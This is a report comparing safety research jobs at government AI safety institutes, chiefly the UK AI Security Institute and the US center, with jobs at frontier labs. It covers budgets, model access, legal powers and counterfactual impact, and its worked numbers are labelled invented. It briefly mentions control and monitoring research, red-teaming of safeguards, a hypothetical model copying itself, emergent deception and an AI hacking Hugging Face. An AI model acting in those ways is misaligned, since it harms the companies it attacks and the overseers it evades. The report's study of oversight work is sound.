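# Government AI safety institutes as an alternative to frontier labs for safety researchers

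## What the state institutes are

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models and research how to make them safer. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. Their technical staff do much the same work as the safety teams at the companies that build the models, and some of the British institute's senior staff came from those companies. A researcher who wants to reduce the risks of advanced AI can therefore choose between a state institute and a frontier lab.

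A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model is a very large neural network that learns its abilities from data, so even its developers cannot tell from the code what it will do in a new situation. They have to test it, and much safety research starts with those tests.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defined AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", whether or not anyone intends the harm. This definition is broad enough to cover everything from biased software to human extinction. The research areas of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) give a more specific picture of the work compared in this report. Alignment researchers study how reliably models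 behave as intended and how to improve that. Others work on control, which means overseeing a model that may be somewhat misaligned, or on safeguards, the features meant to stop a user from getting dangerous help. Further teams measure how far models can assist a cyber attack, carry out AI research on their own, copy themselves or manipulate people.

Most of this work depends on model evaluations. A tester picks a property to measure, say the ability to break into computer networks, and builds tasks that require it, such as breaking into a mock network with a planted flaw. The model gets tools and a limit on time or attempts. The tester runs the tasks many times and compares the scores with those of human experts or earlier models. To test safeguards, the tester tries to write prompts that get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. When outsiders do any of this before the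 developer releases the model, it is called pre-deployment testing.

An evaluation measures a system but does not certify it. DSIT wrote in 2023 that evaluations were not a pass/fail test and might not find the limits of what a system can do. A model that fails a task may succeed later with better prompts or tools. The results can still be quite precise. The AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

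### The UK institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team of researchers inside government that the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100m. That November the government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the Taskforce, stayed on, and its researchers became the institute's first staff. The Taskforce had also been responsible for finding uses for AI in public services, but DSIT kept that work among its policy teams and left the institute with testing and research. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" (Kyle, 2025).

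In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT, where AISI was a directorate, and divided its functions among other departments. Responsibility for AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. Most descriptions of AISI are out of date and still place it in DSIT, as its own website did at the end of November 2026.

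The leadership has also changed. Jade Leung, who helped build the research programme as chief technology officer, stepped back to become vice-chair at the end of September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, listens to the present directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They briefed him on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and he drew on conversations with the institute when he appeared before a parliamentary committee on the day it published the letter.

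AISI's baseline budget is £66m per financial year. In 2023 DSIT promised to hold annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120m. The institute has over 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. It can also mobilise more than £15m in grants for researchers outside government. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026, AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

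Computing power matters nearly as much as money, because experiments on large models need large numbers of specialised chips. AISI has priority access to public computing worth over £1.5bn, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. That figure is the value of a national programme that AISI shares with other researchers, and is separate from the institute's budget. The frontier labs spend many times as much on computing each year. But AISI has no products, so unlike a lab, it does not have to divide its computing between safety research and the training and running of products.

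### The US center

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. The government announced it in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and appointed Elizabeth Kelly as its first director in February 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. It started with $10m and a consortium of outside organisations, which had more than 280 members by the end of 2024. The Trump administration has since renamed it twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

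Though its name has changed, the center is still part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with an emphasis on cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and helps industry write voluntary standards. The center is also meant to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, a task with no equivalent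 in AISI's account of its own work. Its listed tasks do not include alignment or control, two of AISI's named research areas.

A researcher need not become a federal employee to work there. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, which predates the latest name change, also describes guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits.

The center's budget is very small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put it at $10m a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, and noted that the center had no permanent director. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on the grant-funding site Granted AI and a weaker source, gives the same $10m for fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives an operating budget of $15m instead. The two figures may cover different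 things. The lower one is the safer baseline, and even the higher one is less than a fifth of AISI's budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the center into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100m a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The budget also roughly limits the number of staff. At $250,000 per person for salary and overheads, which is not generous for people frontier labs want to hire, $10m pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

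| | AISI (UK) | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Frontier AI Taskforce, April 2023; institute from November 2023 | Announced November 2023; first director February 2024 |
| Parent body | Cabinet Office (DSIT until July 2026) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Baseline budget | £66m a year | $10m a year (ABC News); $15m (IFP) |
| Technical staff | Over 100 | About 40 at most on $10m (rough estimate) |
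| Main work | Testing before and after release; research on safeguards, alignment and control; grants | National-security evaluations; assessments of foreign models; guidelines and voluntary standards |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### Institutes elsewhere

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in 10 other countries, including France and Japan, and notes that Britain often helped to set them up. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes in an international network. Several institutes, including the American one, run their tests on Inspect, a free software framework that AISI built. The British and American institutes have also evaluated models together, beginning with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The EU AI Office is a different kind of body. It is the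 part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind well-known chatbots, and companies that break those rules can be fined.

### Research body, standards body, regulator

Research bodies, standards bodies and regulators differ in their legal power. A research body produces evidence that nobody is required to act on. A standards body writes down agreed methods, such as how to run a test or what to record about it, and organisations follow them by choice unless a law or a customer's contract makes them compulsory. Legislation allows a regulator to demand information, give orders or impose penalties.

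Where researchers work affects what can happen to their findings. Suppose someone discovers a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. At a research body, they tell the developer and brief ministers, then have to persuade them to act. A standards body can turn the discovery into a test that every careful developer is expected to run, though this may take a year or more. A regulator can use it as grounds for an order or a fine. At a frontier lab, the researcher can take it straight to the colleagues who train the model, who may fix the fault within days, but the company's management decides whether to ship before it is fixed.

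AISI was designed as a research body, and it cannot compel a lab to hand over a model. DSIT stated at the outset that the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Ministers have kept to that position. When asked in Parliament in October 2025 whether the government planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government by describing its commitment to "rigorous, scientific research" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In April 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan described AISI's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

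Research and standards work have become harder to separate. The new funding from HM Treasury is partly for developing technical standards. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. If other countries adopt them, AISI's researchers will have a way to influence labs that they lacked in 2023, though still not a binding one.

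The US center has combined the two functions for longer, as one would expect of a body inside NIST. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on the center's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is how much better a person can do a task with a model's help than without it. Publishing a draft, collecting objections and revising is the ordinary way to make a standard. The center still publishes guidance, and NIST's news page carries an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August 2026, so the ABC News report that the center has stopped publishing its research is too strong as a description of its overall output. But Congress has asked why the center no longer makes public its reports on how safely certain systems perform, and the absence of those reports is a real loss.

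### The question

This report compares safety jobs at state institutes and frontier labs by their counterfactual effect on the risks of advanced AI, meaning the difference between what happens if a researcher takes the job and what would happen if they didn't. Salary, colleagues and the good an organisation does overall do not settle which job would reduce those risks more. If a lab would have filled an important job the next week with somebody almost as good, the researcher who takes it adds only the difference between them. A more modest job that would otherwise have stood empty for a year may be worth more.

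That difference concerns disasters that do or do not happen, so nobody can observe it directly. People can observe whether a researcher's work changes how a lab trains or releases a model, what a government decides, or what other researchers can do. The question is whether a given researcher would cause more of these changes, and more important ones, at a state institute or at a frontier lab.

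## The argument for an institute and the argument for a lab

A researcher who thinks a state institute is the better place to reduce the risks of advanced AI has to believe six things:

1. A researcher can do good safety research outside a frontier lab.
2. An institute gets enough access to models to do it.
3. Its findings change what labs or governments do.
4. The institute will keep its mission long enough for the work to pay off.
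5. One more researcher adds more there than at a lab.
6. The work does not speed up AI capabilities or lend credit to a race between labs.

The argument for an institute depends on the claims about research, access, influence and survival all being true. Good research achieves nothing if it never reaches a lab or a minister, and neither does an influential programme if a new government closes it within a month of taking office. Someone who accepts all four claims can still prefer a lab, because labs do safety research too and an extra person may add more there.

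### Why researchers choose institutes

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined AISI, where he became chief scientist. When he moved, he thought most of the safety research he would have wanted to do belonged in a lab, which had the scale and the deepest access to models. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he was leaving the institute, he calls that view "a bad take". Some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as experiments that need full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) or complete access to the inner workings of the most capable models. But he writes that lab researchers easily come to see this part of the field as the important part, and that shared culture and some groupthink then keep their safety efforts within a narrow range of strategies, which may not be enough.

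Irving was also using that post to recruit his successor, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. He is now moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and starting a non-profit for alignment research. This suggests that good research can happen outside labs, but it is little evidence for doing it in government.

Better evidence for the value of outside research comes from Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's safety team for artificial general intelligence. In December 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most useful external research for his company had probably been the control work of Redwood Research, a non-profit. Redwood distinguished models that a developer can trust to monitor others from models it cannot trust, and showed how to score monitoring schemes for safety and usefulness. Shah expects Google DeepMind to rely on this kind of argument to make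 the case that its Gemini models are safe to use inside the company.

AISI promises recruits more access than most non-profits can. Its job advertisement offers early access to several unreleased frontier models and "ample compute", though an advertisement is weak evidence of what researchers get in practice.

The argument that an extra researcher adds more at an institute was originally based on staff shortages. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Irving wrote that technical work close to policy was even shorter of people, especially senior people, than safety research in labs. He asked many others about his decision, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. The institute was new then and has since grown, so an extra junior researcher probably adds less now. The shortage of senior people seems to have lasted, since Irving's farewell post is partly an appeal for experienced research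 directors.

Lower pay may even strengthen the argument for an institute. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that government bodies are at a disadvantage in recruiting because they cannot match what labs pay. If the pay puts off the next-best candidate, the person who accepts the job makes a bigger difference.

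Bloom, who leads a team at AISI, argues in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform* (2026) that the institute's work can have influence whether or not governments become willing to act on AI. If they do, it will matter a great deal whether officials know which rules would work, and Britain could be influential. If they don't, AISI can still make it easier for labs to do the right thing, and it can put pressure on them by showing that a safeguard fails or a safety argument is flawed. Xander Davies leads a team that does this by attacking models and reporting the weaknesses to their developers, who try to fix them. Davies, an American, chose AISI over a tech job in San Francisco, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The work is less attractive to a researcher if governments stay unwilling, since Bloom expects the pressure on labs to produce only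 "marginally better solutions".

Both men write mainly about the British institute. Their reasons carry over poorly to the US center, whose listed tasks include neither alignment nor control. Neither says much about whether an institute will survive politically, though Irving writes that the room for useful government action seemed to shrink after he joined and has recently grown enormously. That makes this a good time to join, but the value of the job can also change quickly for reasons outside researchers' control.

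### Why researchers choose labs

Shah agrees that outsiders have good ideas, but he thinks his team already has plenty and lacks people who can get them into the product. For each version of Gemini, the company has to produce a single set of weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Those weights have to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from refusing dangerous requests to running fast and handling many languages. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at several of the others, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time, and somebody has to see each one through.

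An institute can recommend such a change and show that it works on a test model, but its staff can't work inside the company to get it adopted. This is the best reason to work at a lab. Shah, who runs one of these teams, calls company safety teams "probably the biggest force for what actually happens on a technical level".

His colleague Neel Nanda, who leads a team studying the inner workings of models, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that a safety method must solve a problem the company cares about, without making the model noticeably worse, to get into a frontier model. The company also weighs the cost of running the method and the work of building it. For example, a company will not switch on a monitor that detects users planning a cyber attack if it also flags a small share of ordinary users. Academic papers often don't test for such false alarms, Nanda said, and an outsider without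 the company's traffic would find it hard to do so.

Nanda also gave a reason to think that safety staff at a lab make a difference. He thinks everybody there is busy and almost nobody has the job of looking for missed opportunities. As a result, many safety measures that nobody at the company opposes happen very late, or never, unless a safety team pushes for them. He used to assume that someone would already have adopted any safety measure that made money, and that the company would block any that didn't.

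Labs also offer stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. How much these advantages matter depends on the research. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Your Biggest Lever*, 2026), host Nathan Labenz pointed out that bad behaviour such as deception can appear abruptly from one generation of models to the next. An alignment researcher who has only the best open model may therefore be working on the wrong problem. He thought access to the strongest models matters less for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, because so much about even the open models is still unexplained.

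Other advocates emphasize what a whole company can do. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, told Wiblin in July 2025 that a leading company can help in three ways. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy. It can attract staff by becoming known as responsible, so that competitors have to improve too. It can also tell the world how its models behave in use. Some evidence suggests that labs copy each other. OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced safety frameworks within about a year of Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them.

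These are mostly reasons to want a safety-minded company to exist, and one researcher does only a small part of its work. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he is married to Anthropic's president. He said the main thing a non-profit could have offered him was neutrality, but nobody would have believed he was neutral. He also said he does not think everyone concerned about AI safety should work at Anthropic.

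Some jobs hardly exist outside a lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained that he was joining Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. Only people at Anthropic can help write that document, though outsiders can criticise it. Carlsmith joined despite believing that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company has an adequate plan to prevent this. He also took seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care most about safety.

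Labs pay far more than governments, and much of that pay is company shares, which may affect a safety researcher's judgement. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader argued that people who assess a model should not stand to lose a fortune if they find it unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that the shares had almost no effect on their own decisions. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real but planned to take the shares for now, partly because of how much he could donate. Bloom says AISI staff can't have significant conflicts of interest, though he admits that junior staff may hope to work at a lab later, which would give them a reason to impress one.

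80,000 Hours does not take a side. Its review, last substantially rewritten in August 2024, recommends some safety and security jobs at labs, warns readers off most other jobs there, and puts AISI and the US center at the top of its list of alternatives. Co-founder Benjamin Todd said much the same on The Cognitive Revolution in May 2026. He considers labs among the best places in the world for alignment and control research, partly because researchers there can see their ideas put into practice. But he is suspicious when people conclude that they can do the most good at a famous company that pays extremely well, and he wants them to have a concrete plan for what they will do there. He has also noticed that people who disagree with a company's mission tend to stay only a couple of years.

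People already inside a lab face a slightly different choice. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* (2026) urges them to use their influence while they have it, and gives Jade Leung's move from OpenAI to AISI as an example. In 2024, when several people were leaving OpenAI, Akash wrote in *Akash's Shortform* that lab staff who doubted they were making much difference should probably go into government. Someone replied that this would cause "evaporative cooling", where the people most worried about safety leave and those who remain care less about it on average. Todd shares this fear. It is a good argument against telling everyone to leave, but it gives one person little reason to stay in a job where they achieve nothing.

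### Does safety work at a lab speed up AI?

Some critics think safety research at a lab does more harm than good. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues, among other things, that research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. The more common worry is that safety research speeds up AI development by making models more profitable. A model that reliably does what its users want is a better product, so it brings in revenue and investment that the lab spends on stronger models, leaving everyone less time to prepare for them. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the lab trains it to give answers they would rate highly. Many people consider it a safety technique, but it also helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted.

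Irving worried about this when he worked in labs. He thought the safety benefits outweighed the harm in many cases, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". At AISI he felt confident that his work was good overall.

Nanda accepts that good safety work usually improves capabilities, and does not think this counts against it. Safety researchers are trying to build models that do what people want, so he would be suspicious of a technique that made models no more useful. He makes an exception for evaluations, which help in a different way. He proposes judging work by whether it advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general, which is a sensible test but hard to apply in advance.

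His reply also creates a problem for the lab side. If a safety technique makes a product better, the company has a reason to pay for it anyway. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026) presents a simple economic model in which a company keeps spending on safety until another dollar there earns it no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. If a researcher does commercially useful safety work, the company would have got that work done without them. Nanda would answer that companies are not run so efficiently. They fix a problem once it becomes urgent, usually by adding more training data, and he doubts that this would work for deception. He wants better methods to be ready before the company needs them, and a safety researcher at a lab probably adds most by preparing those methods.

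The same reasoning applies to institutes. An AISI researcher who finds a way past a chatbot's safeguards may be doing work the developer would otherwise have paid for. This is more likely now that an AI has hacked the company Hugging Face, which gave labs a stronger commercial reason to invest in safety and security. Labs have much less reason to fund ambitious alignment research that may never work, or methods for checking whether countries are complying with a treaty. Such research therefore has a larger counterfactual effect, wherever it is done.

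The essay also argues that safety work can backfire by preventing the small, visible failures that lead governments to act. If so, an institute that demonstrates a danger to ministers may do more good than a lab that quietly removes it. But relying on such failures would be reckless, because nobody can be sure that the first serious one will be small.

Working at a lab may also make the race between companies look more respectable. Carlsmith worried that people would trust Anthropic more because he had joined it, and he published his disagreements with the company partly for that reason. Karnofsky responds to the charge of racing by arguing that most of Anthropic's competitors don't want to slow down and would be delighted if it dropped out. He concedes that progress would slow slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. All else equal he would welcome that,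 but he thinks the overall result would be worse. This defense works only for a company much more careful than its competitors. Institutes can also add to a lab's credibility, because a lab that has let AISI test a model can mention the test when it releases the model.

### A worked comparison

Rough numbers help to show which of these disagreements matter most. **All the numbers below are invented.** Suppose a researcher could do equally important work in either place, and estimates its value like this:

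*value = chance the programme survives × chance of the needed access × chance that someone acts on the result × counterfactual share*

The counterfactual share is the part of the effect that would not have happened without this researcher.

| | Institute | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the needed access | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Chance that someone acts on the result | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual share | 0.7 | 0.25 |
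| Value before allowing for survival | 0.126 | 0.119 |

The lab offers more access and influence, but the institute makes up for this because the lab would have found someone else more easily. If the lab's programme is certain to survive, the institute is the better choice only if its own chance of survival is above about 94% (0.119 divided by 0.126), which is a lot to ask of any government programme. At 80%, the institute's value falls to 0.101, below the lab's 0.119.

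Lab programmes can end too. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in 2024 after several senior safety staff resigned, reportedly because the company had not given the team the computing power it promised. If the lab's programme also has an 80% chance of survival, its value drops to 0.095, and the institute needs only about 75% to be the better choice.

The answer depends most on the lab's counterfactual share. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.5, with the lab's programme again certain to survive, doubles the lab's value to 0.238, nearly twice the institute's value even if the institute is also certain to survive. A share of 0.5 is quite possible. 80,000 Hours doubts that lab staff are easy to replace, because a job offer suggests that the company expects the person to do better than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that it is short of talent. The share might be 0.5 or more for an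 engineer who can get safety changes into Gemini, the kind of person Shah says he needs, and less than 0.25 for someone who would write much the same papers as the next applicant.

Harm from speeding up capabilities must be subtracted from the lab's value, on the same scale where 1 is the full benefit of a result that someone acts on. The counterfactual share applies to the harm too, since a replacement who did the same work would have sped up AI just as much. The lab's value is then 0.25 × (0.475 − harm), where 0.475 is the chance of access times the chance of action. A harm of 0.1 gives the lab a value of 0.094, just below the institute's 0.101 at 80% survival. If the researcher is harder to replace and the share is 0.5, the same harm leaves the lab at 0.188, still well ahead of the institute.

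A critic cannot argue at full strength both that lab safety work would happen anyway and that it does great harm, because the more easily the lab can replace a researcher, the less of the harm that researcher causes. If the harm exceeds 0.475, however, the lab job does net harm, and being hard to replace increases that harm. A fair calculation would also subtract something from the institute's side, because labs use its findings to improve their products.

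Multiplying averages like this also wrongly treats the factors as independent. At a lab, managers tend to be keenest to act on commercially useful results, which the lab would have got anyway. Suppose half of a researcher's projects are of this kind, with a 0.9 chance of action and a counterfactual share of 0.05, while the other half have a 0.1 chance and a share of 0.45. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.25, but the lab's value falls from 0.119 to 0.043.

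At an institute, the connection between access and action could raise or lower the institute's value. In Bloom's future of high political will, labs would probably give more access and governments would listen more. If access and action are 0.9 and 0.5 in that future and 0.3 and 0.1 in the other, and the two futures are equally likely, the institute's value before survival rises from 0.126 to 0.168. But access is voluntary, and a lab may withhold it from the research most likely to force a change. If high access instead coincides with low action (0.9 with 0.1, and 0.3 with 0.5), the value drops to 0.084, even though the averages are the same.

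A researcher with two offers can replace some of these guesses by asking each team how long the job has been open, who would get it otherwise, and which of the team's last few findings changed a decision.

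## Legal power and what it would add

Two of the guesses in that calculation, whether an institute gets the model it needs and whether anyone acts on the result, depend partly on the law. AISI can only request access and action, while a body with statutory power (authority granted by legislation) can require them. A researcher might therefore expect to do more good at such a body, but that depends on which powers it has and the downsides of using them.

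### Five powers

Suppose a lab notices in its own tests that a new model sometimes tries to copy itself to another computer. A public body that can demand information could find out. If it could also obtain the model, it could repeat the test and look for related behaviour. The power to publish would let it warn other labs even if the company objected, and the power to set binding standards would let it require every lab to run the same test. If it could delay or block a release, it could keep the model off the market until the company fixed the problem.

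A body can have some of these powers without the others. After a plane crash, for example, the US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence, but a different agency writes and enforces the rules for airlines.

| Power | AISI | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | No | No | Yes (AI Act, Article 91) |
| Obtain a model | No, labs share voluntarily | No, labs share voluntarily | Yes, on certain grounds (Article 92) |
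| Publish findings | Yes, but a lab may stop sharing models | Yes, but a lab may stop sharing models | Yes, but it must protect trade secrets (Article 78) |
| Set binding standards | No | No, its standards are voluntary | Partly: the Act sets the duties, and the Office helps to write a code for meeting them |
| Delay or block a release | No | No | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but labs need no licence to release one |

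A public body doesn't need a special law to publish its own research, but AISI and the US center have to consider whether a lab that dislikes a report will share its next model. The EU AI Office can't lose its legal right of access by offending a company, although it has to keep much of what it learns confidential.

Safety researchers at a lab don't have these powers either. They can usually see the model and the test results, but the company decides what they may publish and its executives decide when to release the model.

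### Britain

*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten things British law lacks, including a statutory power to obtain models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The MPs also point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a lab's view of a model's safety differs from the public assessment. The committee can only make recommendations, and the government normally has two months to reply.

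Others in public life have asked for similar measures. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before releasing them commercially, and compared this to safety assessment in aviation and drug development.

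*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, said that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their products, but it did not propose putting AISI on a statutory footing. Most of the measures it announced would strengthen the government's own defences, such as using AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems and planning how to respond when AI agents, which act with little supervision, cause serious harm. Narayan also promised to consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, such as ways to identify and report near misses. According to the statement, AISI still has access to unreleased models because of work with the labs and the US government.

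That day Narayan also said in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he told labs "do not release" a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but this was only a request.

A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), a critic, thinks it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and make developers test their models, with sanctions for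 those who refuse. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, she argues that if an energy company used a lab's model, the bill could cover the lab as a critical supplier. Even on her reading, the government would hold the power, and it would apply only to companies linked to a service the bill protects. AISI might do the testing, but that would not entitle it to see every frontier model before release.

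Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected a general testing law on 6 December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that most frontier AI comes from the United States and China, so a British law could do little to restrain it and might leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself. The government would rather negotiate common safeguards during its G20 presidency in 2027, though the Prime Minister has kept open the option of introducing protections before those talks finish.

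There is some evidence that labs delay releases outside the United States. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that labs delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulation, but Britain has no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%, perhaps data protection rules or the order in which companies enter markets. The extra four percentage points in the EU are a better guide to how many releases stricter regulation might delay or block, though even those may be due to rules unrelated to AI safety.

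Reynolds's argument is also weaker than it looks when applied to labs that already let AISI test their models, because requiring them to continue would add little burden. A British statute would protect AISI if a lab lost interest in cooperating, but Reynolds is right that it would be of little use against the US government. When the White House asked labs in September to hold new models back from AISI, a British law would have left them with conflicting demands from two governments, and an American company would probably have obeyed its own.

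In an undated briefing, the campaign group ControlAI writes that the government promised, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan review, to make AISI a statutory body. Any such promise remains unfulfilled. Giving AISI the power to compel labs to share models would take new legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so a researcher joining now should expect to work without that power.

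### The United States

American legislators have gone further towards writing their center into law, but that alone would not give it power over labs. On 25 June 2026 the House Science, Space and Technology Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would establish the center in statute, under a slightly different name, and authorize $20m a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. That is twice its 2026 budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and could provide less.

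Obernolte himself called $20m a year insufficient for everything the center would have to do. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100m, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but didn't want to set a level that might delay the bill. Over six years, the two budgets would total $120m and $600m. At the rough $250,000 per person used earlier, $20m a year would pay for 80 people and $100m for 400, with nothing left for computing in either case. Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center may hire. For a researcher hoping to work there, the budget and the cap matter at least as much as the center's legal status.

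After committee approval, the full House and the Senate still have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it. If that doesn't happen before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and a member has to introduce it again.

Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft framework that combines a statutory center with frontier safety provisions. The framework would override many state AI laws, some of which already bind labs. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. If the federal rules turned out weaker than the state rules they replaced, the center could gain a firmer legal basis while federal and state governments together lost power over labs.

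The United States might also give the powers to a body other than the center. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and choose which of them assesses each company, so labs could no longer pick their own. Participating companies' fees would fund it.

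The Federation prefers private auditors partly because of two Supreme Court decisions that, in its view, reduce the independence and expertise of federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The concern is even greater for the center, which is not independent. The president would control any power it gained, and a researcher there could find that political appointees decided when to use it.

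### What the White House can already do

The US government has already controlled access to models without giving the center any new powers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to models for testing. The same month his administration blocked two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. It restored access after weeks of negotiations. OpenAI limited new models to "trusted partners" to comply with government requests.

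In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. Labs had previously chosen which partners could try models with strong hacking abilities before a wider release. One of CNBC's anonymous sources said future releases of this kind would need explicit government approval for each partner. The White House denied that it approves releases. An official said testing was voluntary and companies alone decided when and how widely to release a model.

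The official's description doesn't fit what happened to Anthropic in June. That block relied on export controls, which are a real legal power, though Congress created them to keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad. OpenAI's decision is a better example of informal pressure, because the company restricted its own release when the government asked. A company that needs government contracts, or fears being blocked next, has good reason to agree. The claim that every partner now needs approval is less certain, because it comes from one unnamed person.

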